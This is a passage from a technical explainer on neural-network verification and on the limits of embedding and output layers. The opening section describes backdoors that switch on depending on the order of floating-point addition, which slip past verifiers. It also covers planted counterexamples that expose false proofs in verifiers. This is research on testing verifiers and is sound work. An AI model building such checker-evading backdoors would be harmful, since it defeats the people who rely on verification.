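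Their own backdoors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. In double precision, adding 512 ones, then adding 2^53, then subtracting 2^53 gives 512. Starting with 2^53, adding the ones, and then subtracting 2^53 gives 0, because each 1 is lost to rounding. The output of a neuron that computes such a sum therefore depends on the order, and this difference can switch on the backdoor.

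In PyTorch, a common software library, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but only 0.11% when it handled one at a time.

All ten verifier set-ups detected the easiest of the three order-based backdoors but missed the hardest. They also missed a backdoor that responds to a numerical precision different from the verifier's. The hardest order-based backdoor never switched on in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is hard to list every order that a complex system might use.

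Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve this problem, because it would verify the ideal network instead of the one that runs. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such sums by accident, so the danger is mainly in networks from untrusted sources.

### Bugs that have nothing to do with rounding

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in 26 small networks. They trained each network to misclassify the planted inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Because each of these cases contains a known counterexample, any proof of robustness for it is false.

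Three of the four tested verifiers produced false proofs. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second is for splitting on inputs.

| Network | Planted counterexamples | False proofs: alpha-beta-CROWN | False proofs: NeuralSAT | False proofs: Marabou (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, smaller region | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, larger region | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
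| Tanh | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, one channel | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, three channels | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The errors in the first two rows came from a library that alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image, and the library wrongly treated each step as being as long as the window. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Because both verifiers had the same bug, their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right.

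The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and these later turned out to be unsound. ACT's proofs for the same benchmark in 2026 may be right, but the lack of counterexamples doesn't reassure much, because nobody had found any in 2023 either.

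The competition's scoring discourages guessing. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. One benchmark also tests verifiers on 100 logical formulas with known answers, written as networks, half of which are satisfiable.

Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output satisfies the conditions only to within 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise another program's proof.

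### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers support a "no counterexample" verdict with a proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how Marabou does this. Marabou writes each linear subproblem as a set of equations, A·x = 0, with limits on every variable. To prove that a subproblem has no solution, it combines the equations into an expression that is below zero for all allowed values of the variables. Any solution would make the expression zero, so none exists. For example, x − y = 0 has no solution with x between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, because x − y is at most −1.

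The proof branches each time Marabou splits a case in two, and every final case needs its own combination. The earlier network with two cancelling neurons needs one split, so its proof has two final cases.

A separate program, the proof checker, checks the arithmetic in each branch. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that a proof may contain a numerical error even when the verdict is right. Another solver can then supply a proof for the faulty part.

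The main problem with these proofs is their size. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that proofs for even small networks may need a lot of memory. A method that always gave short proofs would show that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the size by removing intermediate results that the proof doesn't need.

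The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou itself and recommends a small, separate checker that researchers can prove correct. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Allowing for rounding in the deployed network

Even a checked proof applies only to an ideal network that never rounds. One way to cover a deployed network is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds calculated this way are valid for a deployed network if the verifier adds numbers in the same fixed order and at the same precision as the network. If the network's order is unknown or varies, the bounds are not guaranteed to be valid.

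The earlier error limit of d·u holds for every order of addition, but it can be very loose. For the sum of 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53, it allows an error of about 1,026, twice the true answer. In a deep network, the allowed error would build up from layer to layer.

Jia and Rinard also consider exact integer-programming solvers. These would probably be slow, and every calculation used to set up the problem would have to be exact too. The result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

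They suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest allowed value removes any numerical error. However, researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks. For an output layer, whole-number weights, biases and features on a common scale would give whole-number logits. As long as none is too large for the computer to store exactly, the order of addition makes no difference, and an exact certificate also holds for the deployed layer.

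## What does a failed search show when no exact check can be run?

For an output layer, a linear programme can settle any case the search leaves open. Other questions have no practical exact check, such as whether any prompt can make a large model output a given token. A failed search may then be the only evidence, and even a thorough one does not prove that no such prompt exists.

How much a failure shows depends on how often the search succeeds when a solution exists. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a solution exists, and let s be the chance that the search finds it if it does. After a failure, the probability that a solution exists is

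p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is one half, a failed search lowers the probability to 1% when s is 99%, but only to 29% when s is 60%. If nobody knows s, we can't calculate the probability from the formula.

A high s isn't enough if p is even higher. In 19 of the Helsinki models, for example, Braid Reflect found a witness for almost every token, but the tokens for which it found none were all reachable too.

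Researchers can estimate s by running the search on problems with known answers, provided these are as hard as the open problem. Repeating a search helps less than it seems to, because the attempts may not be independent. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, there is about a 1% chance of five failures. But if the search always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, attempts after the first add no information.

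A theorem can take the place of a measured success rate, as the perceptron's limit on its number of updates does.

### Missing a solution that exists

Finlayson and colleagues ran a search on a problem they knew had a solution. They generated a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns, like an output layer with 128 classes and 64 features. They drew random feature vectors and recorded how the matrix ranked the classes for each one. Then they used gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, to look for a matrix that could produce the same rankings.

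Three of five attempts succeeded with 48 rankings, and attempts with more than 50 generally failed. A solution existed every time, because the original matrix can produce all of its own rankings, however many there are. Someone who didn't know about that matrix might have concluded that 64 features can't accommodate more than about 50 rankings.

The successful attempts found matrices that differed from the original. Finlayson and colleagues tested each one on 2,000 further rankings from the original matrix, and none could produce any of those rankings. So several matrices can produce the same 48 rankings, yet two of the five attempts failed to find one.

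The search is hard because the matrix and the feature vectors are both unknown, so the inequalities contain products of unknowns. Gradient descent can then get stuck at a point that no small step improves. If either the matrix or the vectors were fixed, finding the other would be a linear programme. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve all cases unless P = NP.

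Sometimes such a search fails because there is no solution. With two features, rotating the feature vector through half a circle changes the ranking by swapping neighbouring classes, and each pair swaps exactly once. Some sequences of rankings follow this rule even though no matrix can produce them, and the smallest example has five classes. A search for a matrix that fits such a sequence would fail in the same way as a search that missed an existing solution.

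### Reading a limit from failed optimisation

A similar question arises in search engines that use embeddings. They store one vector for each document, turn each query into a vector, and return the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query vector. This is an output layer without biases, with documents as classes. The question is whether, for every set of k documents, some query vector ranks those k above all the rest.

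Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested this without any encoder. An optimiser freely chose the document and query vectors, as long as each had length 1. There was one query for every pair of documents, so k was 2. They added documents one at a time until the optimiser could no longer get every query right. The optimiser stopped after 1,000 steps without improvement.

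With 100 documents, the optimiser needed more than 18 dimensions. Weller and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the points of failure and extrapolated it to 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. They concluded that even the largest embeddings in use can't represent all pairs of documents on the web.

They argued that if freely chosen vectors can't solve the task, no real model can. The conclusion about real models would follow if no suitable vectors existed, but the experiment shows only that the optimiser didn't find any.

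### Four dimensions are enough for every pair

Suitable vectors exist in 2k dimensions for any number of documents. For pairs, that means four dimensions. Give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 2 and 4, start with the polynomial

−(t − 2)²(t − 4)² = 96t − 52t² + 12t³ − t⁴ − 64

which is zero at 2 and 4 and negative everywhere else. The query vector (96, −52, 12, −1) therefore gives these two documents the highest score:

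| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 55 | 0 |

The same method works for any pair, and for any set of k documents if the vectors contain the first 2k powers of t.

Requiring vectors of length 1 doesn't change the result. The document vectors can instead be

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt) / √k

with a different angle t for each document. For documents at angles a and b, the function −(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) then takes the place of the polynomial. It is again zero at the two documents and negative elsewhere.

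Geometers call the convex hulls of such points cyclic polytopes, and David Gale described them in 1963. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) use these polytopes to show that 2k features are enough for a language model to split its probability evenly among any k tokens.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 theorem which implies that making every set of k documents retrievable takes at least 2k dimensions once there are at least 3k + 1 documents. (The paper's figure is 2k + 1 because it uses a cut-off score of zero for every query.) The number of dimensions therefore limits k, not the number of documents. With 4,096 dimensions, every set of 2,048 documents can be retrievable, but in a large enough collection some set of 2,049 can't be.

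Some later summaries leave this out. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) states as proven that any fixed dimension makes some top-k results impossible, but this is true only when k is more than half the dimension. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats the failure of leading models on LIMIT, a test by Weller and colleagues, as evidence for this dimensional limit. But LIMIT has only two relevant documents per query, so four dimensions would be enough in principle to retrieve the right documents for every query.

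### What a margin costs

The four-dimensional solution is fragile, which gives Weller and colleagues a stronger case here. If 100 documents are evenly spaced on the curve of cosines and sines, and a query must return the second and fourth of five neighbours, the scores must go up, down, up and down again from one neighbour to the next. On a smooth curve, the height of such a zigzag is at most proportional to the fourth power of the spacing. With a query vector of length 1, the two documents can lead the others by at most about 0.00002. With 1,000 documents, the lead is at most about two billionths, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to resolve in scores near 1.

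A practical search engine needs a larger lead, because encoders are imprecise and developers often round the vectors to save memory. The current version of the paper by Weller and colleagues includes a theorem about this. Suppose that every set of k documents must lead the rest by at least 2γ. The query vectors for any two sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that the number of sets is at most

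(1 + 1/γ)^d

With γ = 0.1, this requires at least 4 dimensions for pairs from 100 documents and at least 12 for pairs from a million. The limit holds for any optimiser. However, it is far below the 18 dimensions in the experiment, and the theorem can't show how much of that gap is due to the optimiser.

No number of dimensions would be enough for sets of 100 documents from a million, although the theorem's lower bound is 425. Bangachev and colleagues show that the best possible γ is about 1/(2√k) when k is small compared with the number of documents. For k = 100, that is 0.05, half the value the calculation requires. The limit arises because the average of 100 document vectors is typically close to the average of the whole collection, so no query vector can separate the two by much.

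They also prove that the smallest number of dimensions that allows a margin of this order is proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. For pairs (k = 2), going from a million documents to a billion raises this number by only about half. Zucchet and colleagues find a similar logarithmic factor for language models whose encoder produces slightly inaccurate feature vectors.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the optimisation with two loss functions, the formulas that measure error during training. They used InfoNCE, as Weller and colleagues had, and a sigmoid loss. After 100,000 steps, the optimisation had succeeded in much smaller dimensions with the sigmoid loss than with InfoNCE, so the cubic curve partly reflects the choice of loss.

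### Fixed documents and trained encoders

The problem is much easier when the document vectors are fixed, because finding a query vector that ranks one set of documents first is then a linear problem, like the exact check for a class. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used this to study 20 real and artificial datasets. For each query, they looked for a vector that ranked the relevant documents ahead of the others, with a penalty for each pair in the wrong order. The vector's recall, the share of relevant documents it retrieves, is a lower bound on the best possible recall.

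This method achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, even with document vectors from DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a dataset where half the queries had 529 or more relevant documents. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% recall and often stayed below 25%. Suitable query vectors therefore existed, but the encoders didn't produce them.

Most of the failures were on new queries. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered every training query perfectly but had a recall of only 6.8% on new ones. A model that stores several vectors per document reached 99.8%.

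Wikum and colleagues also prove that training can be hard even when a good encoder exists. In their artificial task, which documents are relevant depends on whether hidden groups of keywords appear an odd or even number of times in the query. A small network can compute this exactly, but a learner that has access only to averages over the training data needs exponentially many of those averages to do better than chance. This supports Weller and colleagues' claim that practical models face limits beyond the geometric ones, although the obstacle here is learning rather than dimension.

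*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that match images with captions. These models often confuse "a red car and a blue dog" with "a blue car and a red dog". Lo proves that 2k dimensions are enough to distinguish such captions for scenes with k objects. CLIP, a well-known model of this kind, has 512 dimensions. Lo attributes the failures mainly to training, which hardly rewards the distinction because captions that differ only in this way are rare.

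Failed optimisation is better evidence when a theorem predicts it. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers comparisons of the form "a is closer to b than to c". It proves that if the comparisons come from points in D dimensions, accuracy can fall almost to 50%, the level of random guessing, when the embedding has fewer than a certain fraction of D dimensions. The experiments show this drop, and the same optimiser satisfies every comparison when it has enough dimensions, which rules out a broken optimiser. But the problem is easier with more dimensions, so the conclusion about small dimensions still depends mainly on the theorem.

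### Sets of labels

A multi-label classifier can give several labels to one input, such as all the diagnosis codes that apply to a patient's record. Its output layer computes a logit for each label and assigns the labels whose logits are above zero. With n labels, there are 2^n possible sets of labels.

If there are fewer features than labels, some of these sets must be unreachable. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, cite a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover that gives the number of reachable sets when the layer has no biases and no d weight vectors are linearly dependent:

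2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three labels and two features, this gives 6 of the 8 sets. The weights determine which six.

A linear programme like the one for a single class can check any one set of labels exactly, using one inequality per label to require the right sign for that label's logit. But checking every set is impossible. MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, has 8,921 labels, and a record can have up to 80 of them. There are about 10^197 possible sets of exactly 80 labels.

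Grivas and colleagues instead checked the label sets that occur in test data. They used MIMIC-III, BioASQ (medical abstracts, 20,000 labels) and OpenImages (photographs, 8,933 labels). They trained layers of different widths, three times each. The table gives the median number of reachable sets.

| Features | MIMIC-III (3,372 examples) | BioASQ (10,000 examples) | OpenImages (10,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
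| 25 | 229 | 880 | 2,758 |
| 50 | 1,515 | 6,498 | 8,439 |
| 100 | 3,137 | 9,951 | 9,997 |
| 200 | 3,370 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 3,371 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Grivas gives the MIMIC-III test set size as 3,372 but describes the whole set as reachable at 400 features, so one of the two numbers is probably off by one.

For more than nine-tenths of the hospital records, the classifier with 25 features could not output the correct set of codes, whatever values its encoder produced. Even with 50 features, one of the sets it could not output came from a real record with just seven codes, including influenza, anaemia and sepsis.

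If the MIMIC-III test records are a random sample and all their label sets are reachable, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar records have an unreachable set. This doesn't show whether any particular untested set is reachable.

### A layer that can output every small set

Grivas and colleagues also designed an output layer that can produce every set of up to k labels. It uses the same curve as the retrieval example. Each label gets its own angle t, and its weight vector is, apart from fixed scaling,

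(1, cos t, sin t, …, cos kt, sin kt)

For any set of up to k labels, there is a function that is zero at their angles and negative at all the others. Adding a small constant makes it positive at the chosen labels while keeping it negative elsewhere. The first entry of the weight vector provides this constant, so 2k + 1 features are enough. Grivas conjectured that no layer can output every such set with fewer features, and the 2016 theorem cited by Bangachev and colleagues proves this when n is at least 3k + 1.

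This design also replaces the linear programme with a simple count. A set is reachable if and only if the labels, read in order, switch between on and off at most 2k times. A set of k labels causes at most 2k switches, because each separate label adds one at its start and one at its end.

The drawback is that the regions shrink as neighbouring angles get closer, for the same reason that the lead shrank in the retrieval example. Grivas and colleagues add trainable features to enlarge them. The guarantee still holds because the encoder can set the extra features to zero.

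The comparison between the two kinds of layer counts only their trainable features, not the 2k + 1 fixed ones. For BioASQ, k is 50, so 101 features are fixed. The next table gives the total width and the number of test sets whose region contains a ball of radius 1 or more.

| Layer for BioASQ | Total features | Sets the solver found reachable | Sets with a radius of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
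| Ordinary | 100 | 9,951 | 9,950 |
| Guaranteed, 25 trainable features | 126 | 9,995 | 8,174 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Guaranteed, 100 trainable features | 201 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At similar total widths, the guaranteed layer has no clear advantage on the test sets, and its narrower version has far more small regions. However, it comes with a proof that covers every set of up to 50 labels, including those nobody has tested. It also has fewer trainable parameters. On BioASQ, the version with 100 trainable features had about half as many as the ordinary layer with 200, and it predicted labels more accurately.

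The theorem also provides a test of the solver. In the version with 25 trainable features, the solver reported one set as infeasible and had numerical problems with a few others, although the theorem proves that all of these sets are reachable. Their regions were probably too small for the solver to detect.

An encoder would also have trouble hitting such small regions. In most of the models Grivas examined, the label sets the model predicted had regions with a radius above 100. He suggests ordering the labels so that those that often occur together are adjacent, since a run of neighbouring labels needs only two switches, but he leaves this for future work.
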